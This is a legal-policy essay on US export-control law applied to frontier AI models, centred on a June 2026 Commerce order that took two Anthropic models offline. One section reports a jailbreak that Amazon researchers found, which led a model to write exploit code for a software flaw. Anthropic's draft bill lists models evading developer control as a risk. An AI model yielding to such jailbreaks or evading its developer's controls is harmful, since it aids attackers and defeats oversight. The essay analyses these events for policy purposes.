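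Hawley's ban is an activity control that names a foreign country and applies regardless of what the model can do. It could cover an American who helps a Chinese company improve a program for translating menus, whereas the ENFORCE Act would have let BIS exempt such harmless work or ignore it. The ban would be easy to understand, and prosecutors would not have to prove that a model was dangerous or that a spy agency might use it. But it would be hard to defend under strict scrutiny when the forbidden work consists of exchanging ideas, because the government could not plausibly claim that every Chinese research partner serves the military.

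The other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, followed in September 2025. Hawley wrote it with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to join the program and hand over information about their models on request. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

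This bill expressly covers deployment within the United States, which the ENFORCE Act left open, and it counts an open-source release as deployment. The government would therefore not have to treat domestic use, such as a chatbot in an Ohio hospital, as assistance to a foreign power. A developer would have to take part in the testing, but the bill does not require its model to pass. That makes it less of a prior restraint than an export license, although a developer that wanted to publish its weights would still have to deal with the government first. Neither of Hawley's bills has become law.

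### Anthropic's draft and the role of the courts

The June 2026 order made direct regulation more attractive to people who accepted that some models might need restricting. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argued that the government had improvised a licensing system from powers that Congress never designed for AI, without due process for the company. He preferred a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, though he thought it would override too many state laws. The draft would require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo regular checks by licensed outside auditors. Bullock warned that it left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July as the FRONTIER Act.

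Anthropic then circulated its own draft, which Politico published on October 16. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The ENFORCE Act covered similar dangers but did not require the harm to be imminent or set a minimum number of victims.

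The larger difference is that a company under an export control must get permission from BIS and has little chance to challenge a refusal, while Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court and prove its case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would cause the developer, its users and the public.

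This comes close to what the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman*, so a court order under the draft would be much easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than a refusal by BIS. The disadvantage is that a court order takes longer to get. If a developer planned to post dangerous weights the next morning, the department would have to gather its evidence and persuade a judge overnight, because no order could recall the copies once they were posted.

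Safety advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model too hard to stop. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that it told the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. This criticism of the drafting is fair, but a judge would be unlikely to overlook the harm of leaving a model available, since the government could win only by proving that a disaster was imminent. The imminence requirement is a more serious problem, because evaluators might show that a model could help someone make a pathogen long before anyone could show that a particular person was about to do so.

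Critics also objected that evaluators would certify themselves and that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Hashim attributes the draft's limits on the government to Anthropic's experience in June, and describes the draft as the work of a company "now focused on protecting itself". Anthropic's clear interest in making such orders harder to issue does not make judicial review a bad idea.

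The draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. It is less certain that this would prevent BIS from using export controls, because an order that forbids access only by foreign nationals may not count as a suspension. The government could say that Americans could still use the model, but a company that could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones would have to shut the model down for everyone, and could argue that the order was a suspension in practice.

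## The June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models

Congress had passed none of these bills by June 2026, when the Commerce Department used existing export law to take two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service. The department relied on item controls, treating foreign customers' use of the models as an export of the models themselves. The controls lasted 18 days, during which no court ruled on them. A notice under section 744.6 would have avoided the main legal objection to the order, but it could hardly have supported a worldwide order.

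### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

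On June 2, President Trump had already signed an executive order inviting developers to show powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to release the model, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

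At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license to export either model or release it to any foreign person, including U.S. residents and Anthropic employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, and Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's ordinary online portal.

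Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans at home, whom it could serve without a license. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick wrote again on June 26. He dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He left Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

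By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had alarmed officials. It blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised to give government testers computing power for joint research and expanded early access to its most capable new models.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

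Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards are meant to prevent. The two sides disagree about how dangerous it was.

Officials believed the public had gained access to abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyberattack abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours",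 as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic described something much smaller. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its fuller account on June 30 added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic had since given the same task to other models, and every one it tested produced the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own less capable models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

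Those tests are good evidence that the replies Amazon obtained gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence on whether the technique would have worked on more dangerous requests, which is what officials feared. Anthropic says it would not have, because the company had set Fable 5 to refuse many harmless requests as a precaution and the technique got the model to answer only one of those. The government has not published an evaluation that would let outsiders check its claim. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account better than the government's, though Anthropic wanted to resume selling its product.

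Some observers suspected the order had another motive. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

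Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress a different explanation in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said that such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department. But Anthropic says that researchers from the same office have tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department has yet to explain why it thought the old ones were inadequate on June 12.

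### The two authorities in the letter

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS notify a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

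Section 744.22 is the item-based counterpart to the military-intelligence prohibition in section 744.6. It covers the same short list of countries, including China and Russia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The June order, however, applied to people from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about military-intelligence use, but finds no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on that ground. BIS has usually sent such letters about dealings with specific counterparties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

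The government's best answer is that section 744.22(b) covers diversion as well as direct sales. A reseller in Brazil can open an account and pass the login to a unit in Shanghai, so a license requirement limited to Chinese customers would be easy to evade. That reasoning could justify restrictions on resellers, and perhaps on countries where resale is common, but it does not explain why Anthropic needed a license to serve a British government laboratory or its own engineers. Lutnick exempted the engineers two weeks later, which suggests he could have done so at the start.

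Section 4817 suits a worldwide order better because it has no list of countries, but its procedural requirements are a weakness. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether his department had completed the interagency and public notice process that they believe section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that the is-informed letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because such letters follow a different procedure from license applications.

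That is a plausible answer for a notice under section 744.22. It is less convincing for section 4817 if the four members have read the statute correctly, although the government could reply that an interim control has to be quick to be useful. The department thus had one power that it could use quickly but only for a few countries, and another that applied worldwide but may require a slower process. Citing both probably did not allow it to act quickly worldwide.

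It was also unclear what item the department was controlling. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the EAR, technology has to be for developing, producing or using something else, and Lutnick did not identify what that was for Fable 5.

BIS could have reduced some of these problems by listing the models publicly. Mayer Brown suggests using the 0Y521 series, a holding category on the Commerce Control List, with technical thresholds that every developer could read. That would have answered the complaint that the department had singled out one company, but not the question of whether a customer who types a question into a chatbot receives an export.

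### Whether remote access is an export

According to HEAL Security, the department's letter required a license to send or take the models out of the United States, move them between or within foreign countries, or release them to a foreign person in the United States. A customer in Toronto who uses a model on a server in Virginia does not obviously cause any of these transfers, because she receives text while the weights and source code stay where they are.

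BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing, which Mayer Brown says companies have relied on widely, support the view that nothing has been exported to her. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that if access is not a release, the department had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

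The government could cite distillation, the training of a copy of a model on the original's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a determined engineer can work backward from it to the source code. The comparison works well for an ordinary customer but is weaker for a laboratory that sends millions of carefully chosen questions. Even so, a rule aimed at that laboratory would not need to cut off everyone else.

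Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both cite the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS lacks this power, since the House would not have needed to pass a bill granting a power BIS already had. This is modest evidence at best, because one chamber's opinion in 2026 does not determine what Congress meant in 2018. BIS's conduct is stronger evidence. When it wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips that November, it attached the license requirement to the chips rather than declaring that renting them is an export.

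The order's legal basis was much stronger for the weights, because handing over a copy is an export in the usual sense. But Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights would not affect ordinary users and would mainly restrict the company's foreign staff.

Anthropic could in theory have kept both models online, reasoning that the letter required a license only for exports and that answering questions is not an export. The June 26 letter shows that the department would have disagreed, because in it Lutnick excused Anthropic from needing a license to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5 to organizations that would, as far as is known, only use it remotely. An executive who guessed wrong could have faced prosecution. With 90 minutes to decide, hardly any company would have taken that risk, even if its lawyers thought the argument was good.

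### Individual replies as controlled technology

Rozenshtein also considers a theory that avoids the problem of access. Export controls cover some equipment and software for attacking computer networks. If a user in Moscow got instructions from Fable 5 for building such software, the instructions themselves might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would plainly have released them to him. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* had made the related point that the debate over chips and weights was distracting attention from what models produce.

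The theory seems right for some replies. An engineer who emailed the same explanation to Moscow might well need a license, and there is no obvious reason why that should change because a model wrote it. But the theory does not match the order. As the Harvard essay points out, Lutnick named the two models but did not mention their replies or identify any controlled item that the replies would help someone build. The order also covered translations, contract drafts and everything else a foreign customer might ask for, nearly all of which has nothing to do with controlled items.

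The government could defend the ban as a precaution by arguing that Fable 5's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous replies. Rozenshtein notes that under this defense the legal question would depend on whether the safeguards worked, so a judge would have to resolve the dispute over the jailbreak. Anthropic's tests would then weaken the government's case, because the department had not restricted other models that gave the same answers. The defense would also invite strict scrutiny under the First Amendment, because it would justify restricting text based on what the text explains.

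### A notice under section 744.6 instead

Before Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security pointed to the Commerce Department's power to notify companies about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, the power behind section 744.6(c). Lutnick did not cite that section, but he could have tried to rely on it.

The dispute over exports would then have mattered much less. A subscription is a contract and answering prompts is a service, so both can be "support" even if nothing is exported. The advisory opinions that treat cloud computing as a service are a serious problem for the June order, but here they would have helped the government. The government also would not have had to show that a model is "technology". In its 2021 rule *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security made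 clear that the restrictions on U.S. persons apply even when an item is not subject to the EAR.

| | The June 12 order | A notice under section 744.6(c) |
|---|---|---|
| What the government must show | An export, transfer or release of the model | An activity that could involve "support", such as a service |
| Foreign use of a hosted model | Covered only if remote access is an export | Covered if the service could support a listed program or agency |
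| Transfer of the weights abroad | Covered | Left mainly to the item rules |
| Recipients | All foreign persons | Weapons programs, and military intelligence in the listed countries |
| Effect on ordinary customers | Anthropic shut the models down for everyone | Few would lose access if the notice followed the list |

The drawback of such a notice would have been its short list of recipients. BIS could have told Anthropic that it needed a license to serve Chinese or Russian military-intelligence units, or resellers known to supply them. The notice would not have covered criminals. It also would not have covered civilian spy agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security, because BIS never adopted its 2024 proposal to include them. The weapons listed in section 744.6 do not include tools for cyberattacks either. The section would have been far more useful to the government if the jailbreak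 had unlocked help with biological weapons, because the prohibition on biological weapons support applies worldwide and appears in ECRA's licensing provision.

BIS might have tried to stretch the notice by informing Anthropic that serving *any* foreign customer "could involve" support for military intelligence, because the company cannot tell which customers are spies. The 2022 chip notice offers some precedent, since it covered every advanced plant in China without proof that a particular plant supplied a weapons laboratory. But that notice concerned one country and one kind of factory, and BIS had an argument connecting the two with weapons. A similar argument about a hospital in Canada would be hard to make. A judge would probably ask why BIS had listed countries if it could ignore the list when issuing a notice, and ECRA's reference to "specific" foreign services would support that objection.

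A worldwide notice would therefore have solved the problem of remote access but not the problem of scope. It would also have raised the dispute over whether BIS may issue notices on military intelligence at all.

A narrow notice would have been much easier to defend. If BIS had identified particular accounts or resellers, Anthropic could have cut them off and kept Fable 5 running for everyone else. But according to Sacks, officials wanted Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and a notice about a few Chinese accounts would have given them little leverage to get either.

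The department could also have combined the two rules, using section 744.22 to control transfers of the weights where diversion was likely and section 744.6(c) to control hosted service to listed users. This would have answered most of the objections to the June 12 letter. Nearly all of Anthropic's customers would have kept access, and the jailbreak would still have worked.

### The Legion lawsuit

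The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its programmers include Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it filed *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States* in the federal trial court in Washington, asking the judge to set the order aside. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports the company's claim that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other law.

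Legion was a good plaintiff for showing how broad the order was. Its Canadian programmers wrote software for lawyers, and the government had not suggested they had any connection to military intelligence. A section 744.6 notice that kept to the list would not have affected them.

The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the order since. An injunction would now have nothing to stop, so the government can argue that the case is moot, meaning that no live dispute remains. Legion could answer that the government ended the controls voluntarily and can bring them back just as easily. Lutnick's June 26 letter would help Legion because he reserved the right to change the license requirements again. But Legion would probably have to show a realistic chance of losing access a second time, and it would also have to get past ECRA's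 limits on judicial review.

Anthropic had the strongest interest in suing but chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies consider doing the same, since cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation. The advice seems commercially sound, because a court could easily have taken longer than 18 days to rule. But if every developer follows it, the courts may never decide whether remote access is an export.

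### Informal review since June

Members of Congress from both parties have objected to the way the department acted. On June 18, the four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, asking among other things whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration which laws it would use to restrict models in the future and how a company could contest a restriction. They warned in their letter that customers who cannot count on American models will turn to Chinese ones (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026).

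The administration had meanwhile begun to influence releases without issuing orders. On June 26, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release.

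The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this practice amounts to licensing. It quotes the June 2 executive order's statement that the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and regards the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The threat may not have been OpenAI's only reason for agreeing to a limited launch, which the company described as a short-term step and the best route to a wider one. But Kessler came close to making the threat explicit when he was asked how the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. He told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary procedure.

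The rules of that procedure are secret. The center says the administration reportedly finished them in early August and declined to publish them, while the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) wrote at the end of that month that the administration had missed its own deadline. A nonprofit watchdog has since sued for the records, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Without published rules, developers cannot tell what test their models have to pass or whether the government has applied the same test to their competitors.

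Informal review can also restrict more than either kind of export control. GPT-5.6's limited launch kept the model from most Americans as well as from foreigners, and Anthropic's new classifier blocks harmless requests from American and foreign programmers alike. The senators asked what legal authority the administration has to obtain changes to a model by raising the prospect of an export control. When a developer agrees to such a change, there is no license decision to appeal or formal order for a court to set aside.

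## How courts would review a new activity control

A company that wants to challenge a federal agency usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A judge can set aside an order if the agency misread the law, ignored evidence or gave no sensible reason for its decision. Congress exempted most BIS decisions from this review. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the APA's judicial review provisions do not apply to the department's functions under ECRA, with two exceptions. One exception preserves formal agency hearings when BIS seeks a civil penalty.

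Besides bringing a constitutional claim, a company can sue on the ground that BIS acted *ultra vires* (beyond its legal powers), or wait and dispute the rule's meaning if the government prosecutes. A criminal court would decide for itself what "support" means, and should resolve serious doubt in the defendant's favor. But few executives would risk 20 years in prison to have a court clarify section 744.6, so most statutory disputes would probably begin with an ultra vires claim.

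### The spinning mill in Xinjiang

In July 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel Textile, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List. It accused the company of using forced labor by Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, which the company disputed. In ECRA, Congress had told the department to list foreign persons who pose a threat under a paragraph about weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and critical infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different paragraph, so Changji argued that the department had no power to list it for forced labor.

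Changji Esquel Textile lost in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The court held that the company had to show that the Commerce Department had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory", not merely that it had misread the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in football.

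Judge Katsas, who wrote the opinion, relied on a general clause in ECRA that lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, unless the law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, and Congress had not forbidden the department to list companies on that ground. Changji argued that by naming some grounds for listing, Congress had excluded the rest. Katsas called that rule of interpretation "a feeble helper" in disputes about agencies, and even weaker in an ultra vires case.

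*Changji* strengthens one of BIS's weaker claims. In 2021, BIS relied on the same general clause to extend section 744.6 to military intelligence, which ECRA's licensing provision does not mention. Under ordinary review, a company could rely heavily on that omission to challenge the extension, but under *Changji* the omission does not itself prohibit it.

Eleven days earlier, in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the same court had rejected an attempt to soften the test. BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and other equipment to listed recipients in France and Pakistan. FedEx settled for $500,000, then sued, arguing that BIS could not penalize a carrier for aiding a violation it knew nothing about. The D.C. Circuit upheld this strict liability for civil cases. It also held that the demanding test applies even though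 Congress withdrew only APA review and left other kinds of review in place. FedEx had also made a due process claim, but the trial judge dismissed it under the most lenient form of review and the company did not appeal the dismissal.

Strict liability matters for AI because companies other than the developer host and distribute many models. Section 744.6 generally requires knowledge. But if BIS ordered a developer not to publish its model's weights without a license, and the developer published them anyway, a website that hosted the weights in good faith might face a civil penalty for aiding the violation.

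*Changji* also limits the claims a company can bring. The judges doubted that an agency acts ultra vires by breaking its own regulations, and they refused to examine whether the department had enough evidence of forced labor. Many limits on activity controls, including the short list of military-intelligence countries, are in BIS's regulations rather than in ECRA. A company might therefore be unable to claim that BIS acted ultra vires by ignoring that list. It also could not easily get a judge to decide whether a jailbreak was as dangerous as officials believed.

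These rulings do not bind courts in California, so a developer in San Francisco could sue there and ask the judge to rule differently. Legion LegalTech, the customer that challenged the June order, sued in Washington, where the judge has to follow both rulings.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference and required judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. This appears to remove much of BIS's advantage. *Is Trade Special?*, a paper on trade law after the decision, explains that the Court relied on the APA, which instructs judges to decide questions of law, and on *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), which held that saying what the law is belongs to judges.

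The first reason does not help a company suing under ECRA, because ECRA makes inapplicable the section of the APA on which the Court relied, but the second does not depend on the APA. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* points out that the Court made no explicit exception for national security. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the government argued in a case about a sanctions listing that deference in such cases comes from the separation of powers and never rested on *Chevron*. Huang (2026) argues against automatic deference to national-security agencies, including deference based on their expertise.

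*Loper Bright* may persuade judges to give less weight to BIS's reading of ECRA, but it probably leaves the ultra vires test in place. That test comes from a 1958 labor case, *Leedom v. Kyne*, which predates *Chevron* by 26 years. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), decided a year after *Loper Bright*, Texas and a local landowner tried to use an ultra vires claim to overturn a license for storing nuclear waste. The Supreme Court majority held that they had merely presented an ordinary dispute about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim, and repeated the comparison of such claims to a Hail Mary pass.

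Some lawyers are still trying to narrow the test. In a May 2026 brief in a federal labor-relations case, the ACLU of D.C. (2026) argued that the test should apply only where Congress has limited judicial review. If courts agreed, it would modestly help most people who sue the government, but it would do little for a company suing BIS, because ECRA limits judicial review.

### The tariff ruling

President Trump used IEEPA, the sanctions law, to tax imports from nearly every country, relying on the power it gives the president to "regulate" importation. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that when Congress delegates the power to impose tariffs, it does so clearly and sets limits, and that it had done neither in IEEPA.

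The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress to claim an extraordinary power. Roberts applied it, joined only by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, and would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs in this way. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps.

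A developer challenging an export control could not count on five justices to apply the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts rejected a foreign-affairs exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone in peacetime, but he did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign relations. Restricting help to a foreign army is closer to the President's own responsibilities than taxing imports is.

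Parts of the opinion that all six joined also favor the government. Roberts described IEEPA's powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which fairly describes section 744.6. He also distinguished an older case that upheld fees on imported oil, because the statute in that case let the President take whatever action he deemed necessary. ECRA's general clause is similar, but it requires the action to be necessary, not just that the Secretary deem it so.

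The Court's approach to the case might help the developer more. Roberts asked what IEEPA means, not whether the President's error was extreme, and a developer could ask for the same treatment. The government would reply that IEEPA has no equivalent of ECRA's exemption from ordinary review, and a judge in Washington would probably agree.

### A notice about serving a model

Suppose BIS traces several accounts to Chinese military intelligence and notifies the developer that serving them "could involve" support for that intelligence service or for a weapons program. The developer would almost certainly lose a challenge to the notice. It might object that Congress wrote "involves", not "could involve", but under *Changji* a difference in wording is not enough. The notice would also be an ordinary use of export law, directed at known foreign users.

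A notice covering every foreign customer would be much more vulnerable to challenge, because ECRA refers to "specific" weapons and foreign services. The government could answer that "specific" describes what Congress authorized and does not forbid anything, so the general clause can authorize the broader control. *Changji* offers some support, but adding a company to an existing list is a smaller step than requiring permission for most of an industry's foreign business.

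The tariff ruling gives a judge reasons to take that difference seriously. Roberts gave weight to the fact that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, and to the breadth of the power claimed. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the June order as an unprecedented use of export-control law. Even BIS's 2022 notice on Chinese chip plants was far narrower. A court could uphold a worldwide notice or strike it down, and the result might depend on where the developer sued.

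The outcome of a challenge to the June order could have depended on which test the court applied. Rozenshtein called the order's legal framework "facially plausible" but thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. That doubt could have been enough to defeat the order under ordinary review, though the plausible argument might have saved it in an ultra vires case.

If BIS used section 744.6 to require licenses for serving American hospitals, a court could much more easily call its error extreme, because ECRA's controls are mainly about foreign threats.

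### A notice about releasing weights

A developer that BIS ordered not to publish its weights would have an argument that Changji lacked. ECRA bars BIS from restricting exports of items that IEEPA protects as informational materials. The general clause cannot override this specific prohibition, because the clause excludes anything the law otherwise prohibits.

The government would argue that the prohibition protects exports of items and does not mention activities. This is literally correct, but a judge might find it evasive, because BIS would be restricting what the developer does only to stop the export of a file. If Congress told BIS not to restrict such files, BIS should not be able to avoid that instruction by calling the restriction an activity control.

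The developer would still have to persuade the judge that weights are informational materials and that none of IEEPA's exceptions applies. No court appears to have decided this. An agency's error is hard to call plain when the legal question is open, so the developer could lose its ultra vires claim even if it has the better reading of ECRA. The developer would also have to explain why publication is not "support", since BIS could rely on the vagueness of that word.

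BIS's exclusion for published software would help a developer less in an ultra vires suit than in a criminal prosecution. A defendant could cite the exclusion to show that the rule did not cover its file. In an ultra vires suit, the government would answer that the exclusion is only a regulation and that *Changji* casts doubt on whether a court can enforce it. The developer would probably do better to lead with its First Amendment claim, which does not require proof that BIS's reading of ECRA was plainly wrong.

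### What the bills in Congress prove

Critics of the June order cite the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS lacks power over remote access. They could also cite the ENFORCE Act as a sign that BIS lacks power over Americans' work on AI.

Changji also made this argument, pointing out that both houses of Congress had passed versions of a bill that would have added serious human-rights abuses to the paragraph the company relied on. The D.C. Circuit replied that the bill would have settled the dispute over what ECRA meant, and would have required the department to list abusers, which it could already choose to do. More fundamentally, a later bill is not a legitimate guide to what an earlier Congress meant, even when a judge reviews the question afresh.

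The second part of that reply does not fit the AI bills, which would mostly permit controls rather than require them. The reply about clarification fits well, because McCaul's complaint that BIS lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems is consistent with BIS having unclear authority, and a legislator could reasonably vote to remove that doubt without thinking the power was absent.

Courts have given failed bills more weight in major questions cases. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court counted Congress's repeated refusal to adopt a similar program against the Environmental Protection Agency. But the full House never voted on the ENFORCE Act, and the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by a huge majority. Neither bill's history shows that Congress considered the power and refused it.

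A law that Congress enacted in 2022 is better evidence. It added foreign military and security services to the subjects of activity controls, which suggests that the old wording did not clearly cover them. A developer could argue that Congress amends the list when it wants to add a subject, and it has not added AI. That argument is worth making under ordinary review, but it does not show that Congress clearly prohibited activity controls on AI.

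### Vagueness and secret letters

The Due Process Clause forbids laws so vague that people cannot tell what they prohibit or officials can apply them to whomever they choose. The phrase "may assist or benefit" is broad, but a broad rule can still be clear. The knowledge requirement also helps the government's case, because it protects people who help a listed user by accident. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to a ban on giving terrorist groups "training", "expert advice" or "service". A similar challenge by a consultant who knowingly tuned a model for Chinese military intelligence would also fail.

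The developer that posts weights for everyone has a stronger complaint, because it can't tell from the rule whether posting a file is a "service", or how likely military use must be before it "knows" that its release may help. Courts also expect more precision from a rule that restricts speech.

A company penalized for a release could also rely on BIS's statement that the activity rules have long excluded published material. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters because the agency had changed its indecency policy without warning them. BIS would face the same problem if it penalized a release that its policy had appeared to allow.

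An is-informed letter removes most of this vagueness for the company that receives it, but the company may not learn why BIS sent it. Anthropic said in June that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. In the closest precedent, *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. Congress had barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

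A developer would first have to show that BIS had taken away something the Constitution protects. Ralls met this requirement because it owned wind farms. The Supreme Court has long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, so the loss of foreign customers may not count. The loss of American customers is a better basis for a claim, although the government would say that the developer chose to cut them off. According to MLex, Legion claims a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. That claim identifies a property interest, but BIS directed its order at Anthropic, and courts are less willing to give a hearing to someone an order harms indirectly.

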